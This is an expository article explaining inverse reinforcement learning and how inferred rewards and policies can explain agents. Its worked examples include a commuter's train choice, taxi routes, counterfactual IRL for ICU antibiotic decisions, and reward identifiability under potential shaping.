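# Readable rewards and readable policies: explaining agents with inverse reinforcement learning and programs

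## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what could count as explaining an agent?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. These methods produce a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, action or step, and they model the agent as trying to collect a high total of these numbers. An agent here is anything that acts repeatedly on its surroundings, such as a doctor treating a patient, a foraging bee, a robot controller or a language model writing a reply.

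An agent's reward function describes what the agent seeks, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Either could serve as an explanation of the agent. People can read some rewards and policies, such as a short list of weights or ten lines of code. Others are neural networks with millions of parameters, which nobody can read directly.

### States, actions, rewards and values

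Most researchers in the field describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, suppose a commuter is at the home station at eight in the morning. This is a *state*, which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. The commuter has two *actions*, to board a direct train or to board a faster one that requires a change. Each action leads to a *transition* into a new state, which may depend on chance, since the commuter makes the connection only four days in five. The *reward function* R might give minus one for every minute of travel. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the direct train" or "toss a coin".

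Agents usually care about more than the next step, so the theory adds up rewards over time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy. A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the best return the agent can expect if it first takes action a in state s.

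Suppose the direct train takes 40 minutes door to door, and the route with a change takes 30 if the connection holds and 60 if it does not. γ can be 1 because the trip is so short. Then Q(direct) = −40, and Q(change) = 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−60) = −36. A commuter who cares only about average travel time therefore takes the route with a change.

### Turning the problem round

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward that someone has written down and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward from optimal behaviour in a known decision process. They thought a solution could let a machine acquire a skill from an expert, or let a scientist find out what a natural system is optimising.

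Economists had been studying a closely related problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and gives an example of why it is useful to estimate preferences even when behaviour has already been recorded. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little over the years, so past behaviour provides almost no evidence about the effect of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same buyers would do under other taxes.

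Ng and Russell prefer the reward to the policy because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* attributes to them. Abbeel and Ng (2004) repeat the phrase in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call it a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning. One of their experiments shows how much more succinct a reward can be than a policy. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and gave a positive reward to roughly one region in ten. A policy for this grid has to name an action in each of 16,384 cells, while the reward is a list of 64 numbers, most of them zero. Their method approached the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, far fewer than were needed by methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

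That is a fair demonstration of what happens when the reward is short, but it isn't evidence that rewards usually are, because Abbeel and Ng built the world around a sparse reward. Other learned rewards are far from succinct. Rawat and Rust describe an application of IRL to Google Maps in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

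Even if a reward is a "definition", it is not enough to predict behaviour. To predict from "minus one per minute" that the commuter will board the train that requires a change, we also need the timetable, the odds of missing the connection, and an assumption about how the commuter chooses based on what they want.

### From reward to behaviour

That last assumption is the behavioural model, and every IRL method has one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three standard behavioural models.

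The simplest assumption is optimality, which means the agent only ever takes actions with the highest Q(s, a). This is brittle, because a single trip on the direct train would rule out the hypothesis that the commuter's reward is minus one per minute.

Boltzmann rationality allows for error. The agent may take any action, but takes better ones more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σᵢ exp(β Q(s, aᵢ))

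The number β sets how strongly the agent favors good actions over bad ones. The commuter changes trains on 60% of mornings when β = 0.1 and on 98% when β = 1.

The third model is maximum causal entropy. Here the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight on the bonus. The best policy under this objective has the same exponential form as before, with 1/α in the place of β, but with a "soft" Q:

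Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σᵢ exp(Qsoft(s′, aᵢ)/α) ]

The two noisy models differ because of the logarithm, which raises the value of any later state that offers several good options. Suppose the direct train stops where two equally quick streets lead to the office, while the other route ends at a station with only one. With α = 10, the second street adds 10 × log 2, or about 7 minutes, to the direct route's soft value. That raises it to −33, above the other route's −36, and the model now predicts that the commuter takes the direct train on 57% of mornings, even though the reward hasn't changed.

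Skalse and Abate defend the bonus as a rough picture of bounded rationality, arguing that a fallible agent will tend to avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes. Economists derive the same exponential formula from a different assumption. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent chooses without error, and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the agent sees. The commuter's 60/40 split between trains may therefore reflect mistakes, or good reasons that nobody recorded, such as a heavy suitcase on some mornings. The formula fits both cases, but the difference matters for explaining the commuter's choices.

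### Fitting a reward by matching features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, φ might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and w contains the weights the driver puts on these facts. The expected discounted totals of the features under a policy π are its feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

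The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). So if a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε. This holds for every weight vector of bounded size, including the expert's unknown one.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. The number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

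For a test, one of the researchers drove a simulated car in five styles for two minutes each. The algorithm reproduced each style, and the weights behind three of the learned policies look like this:

| Demonstrated style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
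| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.009 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

A stranger could tell the nice driver from the nasty one at a glance from the weights in the first two rows. The weights in the third row describe the driver less well. This driver was indifferent to other cars and crashed into whatever was in the middle lane, yet the weight on collisions is slightly positive, which suggests a mild preference for crashing. The right lane also gets nearly twice the penalty of the left, though the style called only for staying in the middle. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their theory guarantees the performance of the policy but guarantees nothing about the weights.

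### Maximum entropy

Matching feature expectations leaves a good deal open. Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal), and many different policies produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the second question with a principle from statistics: among all the distributions that fit the data, choose the one with the highest entropy, because it commits itself to nothing beyond the data. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a simple formula for the probability of a whole path ζ with feature totals f(ζ):

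P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The gradient used to fit the weights is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals the current weights predict. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up.

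Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show how the maximum entropy model differs from the Boltzmann model. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, but two of them share their first stretch and divide later. Under maximum entropy, each route has probability one third. The Boltzmann model assigns probabilities at each fork, so the third route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. If drivers use all three routes equally, an analyst using the Boltzmann model must conclude that they dislike the third route, though this apparent dislike comes entirely from the layout of the roads.

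They then applied the method to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Each of over 300,000 road segments was a state, and 22 features described road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77% for the Boltzmann model's most likely route and 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The gains in prediction are modest, but the form of the result matters more for explanation, because the researchers could convert the weights into seconds and chart how much a left turn or a mile of local road counts against a route for a taxi driver.

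The path formula needs care when the world is random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a path into two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from randomness in the world. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes, so the model includes a taste for risk that the agent may not have. Causal entropy includes only the part from the agent's choices, measuring how random each action is given what the agent knows when it acts.

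Their derivation also shows where the reward comes from. The method finds the most random policy whose feature expectations match those of the demonstrations. It enforces the match by attaching a penalty weight to each feature, and these penalty weights are the reward weights. The mathematics doesn't require the agent to have anything like a goal, so interpreting the weights as what the agent wants needs separate support.

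### Rewards from comparisons

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour, or doing so costs too much. People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to question x, then

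P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) )

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An option that leads by one point is preferred 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points is preferred 95% of the time. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β = 1. Researchers fit the scores by choosing the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

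A language model is easy to describe as a decision process, except that it comes without a reward. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a Bradley-Terry reward to people's comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. Sun and van der Schaar reasonably count this as IRL, since it infers an objective from human choices. But that objective belongs to the people who made the comparisons. Inferring the trained model's own objective is a separate problem, and the evidence for it is the model's outputs.

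### Copying an agent and explaining it

Much IRL work was meant to imitate agents rather than explain them, for example to make a car drive like an expert or a robot repeat a skill. The most direct way to imitate an agent is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to pairs of states and actions and needs no reward. But a single mistake can take the cloned policy into situations absent from the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes. One way around this problem is to infer a reward and then optimise it. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes the reward in such work as mainly "a mathematical intermediary" for mimicry.

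Skalse and Abate point out that inferred preferences can be wrong and still be good enough for imitation, as long as they help copy the agent, but that understanding the agent requires the right preferences. The reward inferred for the middle-lane driver, for example, produces a successful copy but has a misleading collision weight. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) also treat learning the reward as a possible goal in its own right. Their Bayesian version of IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess.

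Even when people know an agent's correct reward, they can answer only some of their questions about the agent. Jarrett and colleagues give the example of asking how aggressive or flexible a clinician is. These traits are hard to judge from a reward alone, because they may come from the clinician's beliefs or habits rather than from what the clinician wants.

Explaining an agent by its reward can give different predictions from explaining it by its policy. If the direct line speeds up to 34 minutes, "minimises average travel time" predicts that the commuter who changes trains will switch to the direct train, while "takes the train with the change" predicts no switch. Both explanations fit every morning on record before the new timetable. The reward was the better explanation if the commuter weighs up the options each day, and the rule was better if the commuter acts from habit. The claim that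 rewards transfer better than policies holds for agents that replan, so it needs testing on each agent.

Independently of this distinction, some models are readable by construction. For example, a person can read the same 22 taxi weights that generate the predictions. In other cases, researchers train a neural network and then explain it by probing it or by training a simpler model to imitate it, which is called distillation. An explanation made afterwards can be wrong in two ways, since the network may represent the agent inaccurately and the summary may represent the network inaccurately. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the system it is meant to explain, whereas simulatability is how easily a person can work through the model by hand.

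How well an inferred reward can be checked also depends on whose behaviour it explains. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as scientific uses of IRL. Doctors and drivers, unlike bees, can be asked for their reasons, but their answers may not match what they do. Neither animals nor people have a written reward function to compare with the inferred one. For trained control systems and language models, developers often have the reward used in training and can rerun the agent in any situation they like. These systems are therefore the best place to check whether the methods work, although the reward an agent was trained on may not be the one that best describes what it learned to do.

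## How can preferences over "what if" outcomes explain a decision-maker?

The rewards described so far put weights on features of a situation, such as the lane a car is in or the type of road ahead. Such weights help little in explaining a doctor's decision about whether to treat a tumour, because the tumour is the same size today whichever option the doctor picks, and the options differ in their outcomes. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) therefore put the weights on the expected outcomes of each action. Their method, counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), infers from patient records a short list of weights that describes how the doctors traded one outcome against another.

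The reward for taking action a after history h is

R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h]

The history h contains all of the patient's recorded measurements and treatments so far. Y(a) is the patient's condition at the next time step if the doctor takes action a, and E[Y(a) | h] is its expected value given the history. If the condition consists of tumour volume and side effects, w contains one weight for each, and both weights are negative for a doctor who wants both low. A heavier weight on tumour volume describes a doctor who treats aggressively, and a heavier weight on side effects describes a cautious one. Bica and colleagues suggest that such weights could help compare practice across institutions and, together with data on patient outcomes, update clinical guidelines.

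### Two doctors and one patient

Suppose tumour volume and side effects both range from 0 to 1, and two doctors see the same patient and agree on the forecasts.

| Option | Expected tumour volume | Expected side effects | Reward for the aggressive doctor, w = (−0.7, −0.3) | Reward for the cautious doctor, w = (−0.3, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| Do not treat | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.525 | −0.425 |

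For the aggressive doctor, treating scores −0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.50 = −0.43, which is higher than the −0.525 for not treating. The cautious doctor gets a higher score by not treating.

IRL works backwards from decisions to weights. Treatment here removes 0.20 of tumour but adds 0.15 in side effects. If the sizes of the two weights add up to 1, treating is better whenever the tumour's share is above 0.43. So when a doctor treats this patient, we learn only that the tumour's share is above 0.43 for that doctor. Suppose the same doctor declines to treat another patient, for whom the drug would remove only 0.10 of tumour with the same side effects. The cut-off for that patient is 0.60, so the share must lie between 0.43 and 0.60. Records of many patients with different trade-offs narrow the range further, though several sets of weights may still fit.

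This calculation assumes that the doctor looks one step ahead and never makes mistakes. It also needs forecasts for both options, but the records contain the result of only one.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Statisticians call Y(a) a *potential outcome*. A patient has one potential outcome for each available action, and the doctor's choice reveals one of them. The others are counterfactual, and an analyst has to estimate them from similar patients who received the other treatment.

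What-if outcomes are hard to estimate because patients who receive different treatments usually differ in other ways too. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, point out that seriously ill patients are more likely to get aggressive drugs and also more likely to do badly, so a naive model may attribute the bad outcomes to the drugs. When treatment lasts for months, the problem repeats at every step. Last month's chemotherapy affected the size of the tumour, which in turn affects whether the doctor prescribes chemotherapy this month. A variable like tumour size, which influences treatment and also responds to earlier treatment, is called a time-dependent confounder.

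Bica and colleagues make three assumptions standard in this field. Consistency means that when a patient receives treatment a, the recorded outcome is the potential outcome Y(a). Positivity means that after any history, every action has some chance of occurring. No hidden confounders means that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If all three hold, E[Y(a) | h] equals the average next observation among patients with history h who received a, which an analyst can estimate by regression.

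Observational data cannot be used to verify that there are no hidden confounders, as Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017) note in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*. A doctor who notices that a patient looks unwell but does not record it violates the assumption that there are none. Unrecorded information can also distort the inferred reward. In an example from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), sound choices based on an unrecorded blood pressure reading can look like mistakes.

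Positivity is in some tension with IRL. IRL works best when the expert usually picks the better action, but the more reliably the expert does so, the fewer records there are of what happens after other actions. CIRL therefore needs an expert whose choices are generally good but still somewhat random.

CIRL makes its forecasts with the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN), a neural network introduced in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020). One part of the network condenses the patient's history into a list of numbers. A second part uses that list to predict the next outcome, and a third uses it to predict which treatment the patient received. Training adjusts the list until the outcome predictions are accurate and the treatment predictions are poor. The aim is a "balanced" summary in which treated and untreated patients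 look alike, so that the remaining difference in their outcomes reflects the treatment.

### The algorithm

CIRL then follows the feature-matching procedure of Abbeel and Ng, with expected outcomes as the features: φ(h, a) = E[Y(a) | h].

1. Fit the counterfactual model to the records, so that it can supply φ(h, a) for any history and action.
2. Add up the discounted outcomes along each recorded trajectory and average over patients. This gives the doctors' feature expectations, μ(expert).
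3. Pick random weights, find the best policy for them, and estimate that policy's feature expectations. Call this point m.
4. Set the weights to the gap between the doctors and the current point: w = μ(expert) − m.
5. Find the best policy for the new weights and estimate its feature expectations.
6. Draw a line from m to the new policy's feature expectations, and move m to the point on the line nearest to μ(expert). This is the projection step.
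7. Repeat from step 4 until m is within 0.001 of μ(expert), or for at most 50 rounds. Return the weights whose policy came closest to the doctors.

Suppose the policy at step 3 treats too rarely, so that its patients accumulate 2 more units of tumour and 1 fewer unit of side effects than the doctors' patients. The new weights are then (−2, +1), before any rescaling. They penalise tumour and favour side effects, which pushes the next policy towards treating more. The positive weight only corrects the previous policy, and doesn't mean that doctors want side effects. Later rounds make further corrections, and the weights CIRL finally gives as its explanation are one of these corrections. As with the middle-lane driver, the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the weights, so Bica and colleagues use experiments to support reading them as preferences.

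Steps 3 and 5 are the hard part when all the data are old records. Abbeel and Ng could run each candidate policy in a driving simulator and count what happened, but nobody may try out a half-finished policy on patients. Earlier methods for fixed datasets, including the deep successor feature network (DSFN) of Lee and colleagues, can evaluate only policies that already resemble the expert's. CIRL gets around this by asking the counterfactual model what each action would have led to:

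μ(h, a) = φ(h, a) + γ E[ μ(h′, a′) ],  where h′ = (h, a, φ(h, a))

The left side is the discounted total of outcomes if the doctor takes action a now and the candidate policy takes over afterwards. The right side is the predicted next outcome plus the discounted total from the new history h′, where a′ is the action the policy would choose. A recurrent network learns to estimate these totals. Each update starts from a real history and some action, adds the predicted outcome to the history, and moves the network's estimate of the left side towards the right side. Bica and colleagues call this counterfactual μ-learning. Each update goes only one predicted step beyond a real record, and it can use an action that the doctors rarely took. The search for the best policy uses the same predicted histories.

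### Doctors with known preferences

To check the weights, Bica and colleagues simulated a doctor whose preferences they already knew. Without treatment, the simulated tumour's next volume is about 2.5 units above the average of its last five values, and each dose during those five steps lowers it by 2.5 units. Treatment also makes side effects worse. An episode ends when the tumour disappears, when tumour volume or side effects pass a limit, or after 20 steps. The doctor was a neural network trained to maximise a reward with weights the researchers chose. They made its choices partly random and recorded 10,000 patient trajectories.

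One experiment compared CIRL with two methods that share its reward but predict the next step with ordinary supervised learning, one from the whole history and the other from the current observation alone. The true weights were (−0.3, −0.7), which describes a cautious doctor, and each method ran 10 times. CIRL came closest to the true weights. The history-based method correctly gave side effects the most weight, but its weights varied much more between runs. The method without history failed to recover the preferences, which makes sense because the simulated treatments act over five steps and the current observation leaves out most of their effect.

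CIRL's policies also came closer to the expert's total reward than those of any other method tested, across three sets of weights and two discount factors. For the cautious doctor with γ = 0.99, CIRL scored −2.89, against −2.72 for the expert and −3.23 for the next best method, and it matched 81.8% of the expert's actions. A perfect match was impossible because the expert chose partly at random. The gap between CIRL and the expert was wider for a doctor with equal weights, at −3.41 against −2.81.

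These results are good, but the simulation favoured CIRL because the doctor's reward had exactly the form CIRL assumes, a fixed weighted sum of next-step outcomes. Bica and colleagues also report the recovered weights only for the cautious doctor, so the simulation does not show how well CIRL would distinguish that doctor from an aggressive one.

### Antibiotics in intensive care

The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Bica and colleagues studied 6,631 patients who had received antibiotics to find which outcomes best accounted for the doctors' decisions to give them. Body temperature had the largest weight and white blood cell count the second largest, which agrees with medical guidelines. Fever and a high white cell count are signs of inflammation throughout the body, which can mean sepsis. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics on these signs because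 missing a serious infection is worse than giving an unnecessary drug, and they often stop the antibiotics when both return to normal.

CIRL's policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions. An ordinary supervised model that predicts from history matched 77.5%, and the version of DSFN that uses histories matched 75.3%. CIRL was more accurate than DSFN and also more readable, because DSFN's rewards are weights on hidden features of a neural network.

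Nobody knows these doctors' true weights, though, so we can only check the explanation against guidelines. That check is weak, because a simple rule, "give antibiotics to patients with a fever and a high white cell count", would agree with the guidelines just as well. The rule and the reward differ in what they predict about new options. Taken literally, a reward for lowering temperature would favour any drug that reduces fever, including one that doesn't treat the infection. Doctors treating an infection would not accept that drug as a substitute for antibiotics. They use temperature as a sign of infection, so the weight on it probably reflects how much they care about treating the infection.

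Bica and colleagues claim less than that literal reading. They say they don't assume that experts calculate these forecasts or follow a linear reward, only that the weights describe how experts are "effectively behaving". This is a reasonable position for an audit. If two hospitals treated similar patients and one had twice the relative weight on side effects, the difference would be worth investigating whatever the doctors were thinking. The published study doesn't make such a comparison, since it fits one set of weights to the whole dataset. Auditors would also need to interpret a difference carefully, because CIRL infers the weights as if doctors shared the model's forecasts, and a doctor with mistaken beliefs about a drug could appear to have unusual preferences.

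### When more is not always better

A weighted sum also cannot represent many medical goals. With a negative weight on temperature, a patient at 35°C scores better than one at 37°C, but doctors want to keep temperature within a normal range. Bica and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose using medical knowledge to transform the outcomes before weighting them.

Chang and colleagues learned the reward's shape from the data instead. Their reward is a generalised additive model, which gives each outcome its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can inspect the reward one graph at a time. They tested it in a simulated sepsis ward with known rewards. When the true reward was linear, CIRL scored a total of 1.63, close to the expert's 1.71. When it was curved, the additive model scored −0.89, close to the expert's −0.88, while CIRL scored −7.64.

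In the same experiment, a version of the additive model that used the patient's current state instead of the expected "what if" outcome still scored −0.93. Using outcomes brought the recovered curves closer to the true ones, reducing the average distance from 0.36 to 0.28. So in this test, giving the model the right shape mattered far more for performance than using outcomes, which helped mainly with the explanation. Every method had access to the simulator's true dynamics, so the experiment did not test them with bad forecasts.

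Chang and colleagues' hospital results are more worrying for linear explanations. They studied 9,404 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, whom doctors treated with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They fitted a linear reward and an additive one within the same "what if" framework. The two matched the doctors' actions about equally often (74.8% and 74.7%) but often gave opposite accounts of what the doctors wanted. The linear reward was higher for lower systolic pressure, even though the patients' pressure was already too low, and for deeper coma. The additive reward mostly agreed with clinical guidelines, although it was high at a dangerous systolic pressure of around 200. Chang and colleagues think that a linear model compensates for its poor fit by flipping the signs of correlated features.

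A policy can therefore match doctors well even when its reward has the wrong signs, so CIRL's 83.4% accuracy is no evidence that its antibiotic weights are right. In the framework of Chang and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on a training term that pulled the policy towards copying the doctors directly, and fell to 12.9% without that term. CIRL has no such term, so its accuracy depends more on its reward. But that reward has the same linear form that went wrong on the blood pressure data.

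A weighted sum also implies that enough improvement in one outcome can make up for any loss in another. Some people may instead rank their goals, for example by considering side effects only when two treatments are about equally effective. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method for inferring such rankings from choices between pairs of options, and uses cancer treatment as one example.

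### How good are the forecasts?

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2024) dispute the way the Counterfactual Recurrent Network deals with confounding. In *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, they argue that balancing is a heuristic and that it leaves errors in forecasts several steps ahead, however much data is available. Suppose an analyst wants to predict a patient's condition after two planned rounds of chemotherapy. In the records, whether a patient got the second round depended on how that patient responded to the first. Patients who got both are therefore a selected group, and the history available when the forecast is made doesn't include the response that selected them. A sound forecast has to average over the possible responses to the first round.

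CIRL mostly avoids this objection because it predicts one step, adds the result to the history, and then predicts the next. But it adds only the average prediction, which creates a different error. Suppose a patient has an even chance of a temperature of 37°C or 40°C tomorrow, and a candidate policy gives antibiotics above 39°C. The policy would treat half of such patients, but CIRL uses the average, 38.5°C, and so calculates that it would treat none. The error is small when outcomes are predictable, as in the simulation, which had little random noise. It may be larger in intensive care, where outcomes are less predictable.

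It is also unclear whether balancing improves predictions one step ahead. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series*, tested the network with and without its balancing component on simulated tumours, at three strengths of confounding. The one-step error was 0.82 with balancing and 0.85 without it under weak confounding, 1.07 and 1.05 under moderate confounding, and 4.96 and 4.71 under strong confounding. These differences are within the variation between runs. For predictions five steps ahead under moderate confounding, balancing raised the average error from 0.96 to 1.69.

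CIRL's lead over the history-based alternative may not come from correcting for confounding, although Bica and colleagues included the comparison to show the value of that correction. The two forecasting networks also differ in their architecture, and Huang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the correction. A fairer test would compare CIRL with and without the balancing. Users can replace CIRL's forecasting network with a better one, but they should still expect larger errors where doctors nearly always make the same choice, since the one-step error in these tests was about six times as large under strong confounding as under weak.

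### Doctors who make mistakes

CIRL assumes that doctors try to maximise their reward without always succeeding, but it doesn't explicitly model their errors, so frequent errors can distort the weights. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) addresses this by inferring a reward from all the decisions, removing those that most clinicians would consider inferior according to that reward, and learning again from the rest. The resulting policies earned more reward for patients with low blood pressure. Some of that gain follows from how it was measured, because the reward used to score the policies was itself learned from the clinicians' consensus. The method also can't distinguish a minority with good reasons from a minority in error. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) relies less on good demonstrations, since comparisons between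 courses of treatment can be informative even when none of them is ideal.

Luckett and colleagues estimate the errors together with the preferences. They consider a single choice between two treatments and two outcomes, with weight ω on one outcome and 1 − ω on the other. Their method first predicts both outcomes under each treatment. For each candidate ω between 0 and 1, it finds the better treatment for each patient, then measures how well the records fit the hypothesis that clinicians choose the better treatment with some probability. The estimate is the ω with the best fit. Unlike CIRL, the method has a proof that its estimate approaches the true weight as data accumulate, provided the model of the clinicians is correct.

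Errors make preferences much harder to learn. In simulations with 100 patients and a true weight of 0.25, the estimated weights had a standard deviation of 0.06 when clinicians chose correctly 80% of the time, and 0.22 when they did so 60% of the time. With 500 patients, the standard deviations fell to 0.01 and 0.08.

Luckett and colleagues then applied the method to records of antidepressant use in bipolar disorder, weighing relief of depression against side effects. When they assumed that every patient had the same chance of receiving the better treatment, the weight on depression was 0.80. When they let that chance vary with the patient's characteristics, the weight fell to 0.03. When they also let the preferences vary between patients, the weight averaged 0.24. The same clinicians could therefore appear to care mostly about depression or hardly at all, depending on what the analyst assumes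 about their mistakes. In all three versions, the estimated chance that a patient received the better treatment was below 50%, which is worse than choosing at random and casts doubt on all the weights.

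## Can different rewards explain the same behaviour?

The inferred weights in the bipolar disorder study depended heavily on what the analysts assumed about clinicians' mistakes. Even with the right assumption and unlimited data, some questions would remain open, because many reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. A reward is *partially identifiable* when the data can only narrow it to a set of functions. Some differences between the functions in that set are harmless, but others change how a reader would describe the agent.

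### Being in B or arriving there

Suppose an agent can be in one of two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or move to the other, both actions always work, and the discount factor is 0.9. One possible reward, which we call the presence reward, gives the agent 1 for every step that ends in B, so its best policy is to go to B and stay there.

*Potential shaping* takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 produces a new reward, which we can call the arrival reward.

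| Step | Presence reward | Added by shaping | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A → B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
| B → B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| B → A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

A reader would say that an agent with the presence reward likes being in B. An agent with the arrival reward seems to like arriving in B and hate leaving, but it gets no reward for being there.

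Yet the two agents behave identically. Under the presence reward, the better action has a Q-value of 10 and the worse one a Q-value of 9 in both states. Under the arrival reward, the values are 10 and 9 in A, and 0 and −1 in B. The difference between the two actions is exactly 1 in every case, so under either reward an optimal agent makes the same choices, and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes the better action 73% of the time.

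This is because the shaping terms cancel along any path. The γΦ(B) added on entering B offsets the Φ(B) subtracted on the next step, and in the long run only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every return from B falls by 10 whatever the agent does, so the comparison between actions doesn't change. Φ can be any function, so infinitely many rewards fit this agent.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

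Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which rewards produce the same policy under each of the three standard behavioural models. For both Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, two rewards give the same policy if and only if potential shaping and another change, which they call S′-redistribution, turn one reward into the other.

S′-redistribution shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For the commuter, changing trains is worth −30 on the 80% of days when the connection holds and −60 on the rest, or −36 on average. A reward of −41 when the connection holds and −16 when it fails also averages −36. A commuter with that reward would prefer to miss the connection, but nobody could distinguish this commuter from an ordinary one using records of trips under the present timetable.

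Many more rewards can explain optimal behaviour. If the agent always takes the best action, an analyst can assign any value to each state, then choose rewards so that the agent's actions achieve that value and all other actions achieve less. A reward of 1,000 for each step that ends in B fits the behaviour as well as a reward of 1. If there are three options, the analyst can tell from the agent's choices which is best but not which is second best. Noisy behaviour is more informative, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much the agent loses by making it.

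All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy agent rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. An engineer can therefore use any of them to train a policy for that environment. The rewards that fit an optimal agent all have the same best policies but may rank the other policies differently.

Choosing a reward is harder for a person who wants to read it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the model rather than to any estimator, and resolves it with a *normalisation*, an extra rule that picks one reward from the set. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action at zero in every state. If the reference action is "stay", this gives the arrival reward. If it is "move", the result is a third reward, which is about −0.53 for staying in A, +0.53 for staying in B and zero for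 moving. Whether the agent appears to like arriving or staying therefore depends on which reference action the analyst chose, and a reader needs to know that choice before drawing conclusions from a table of rewards.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

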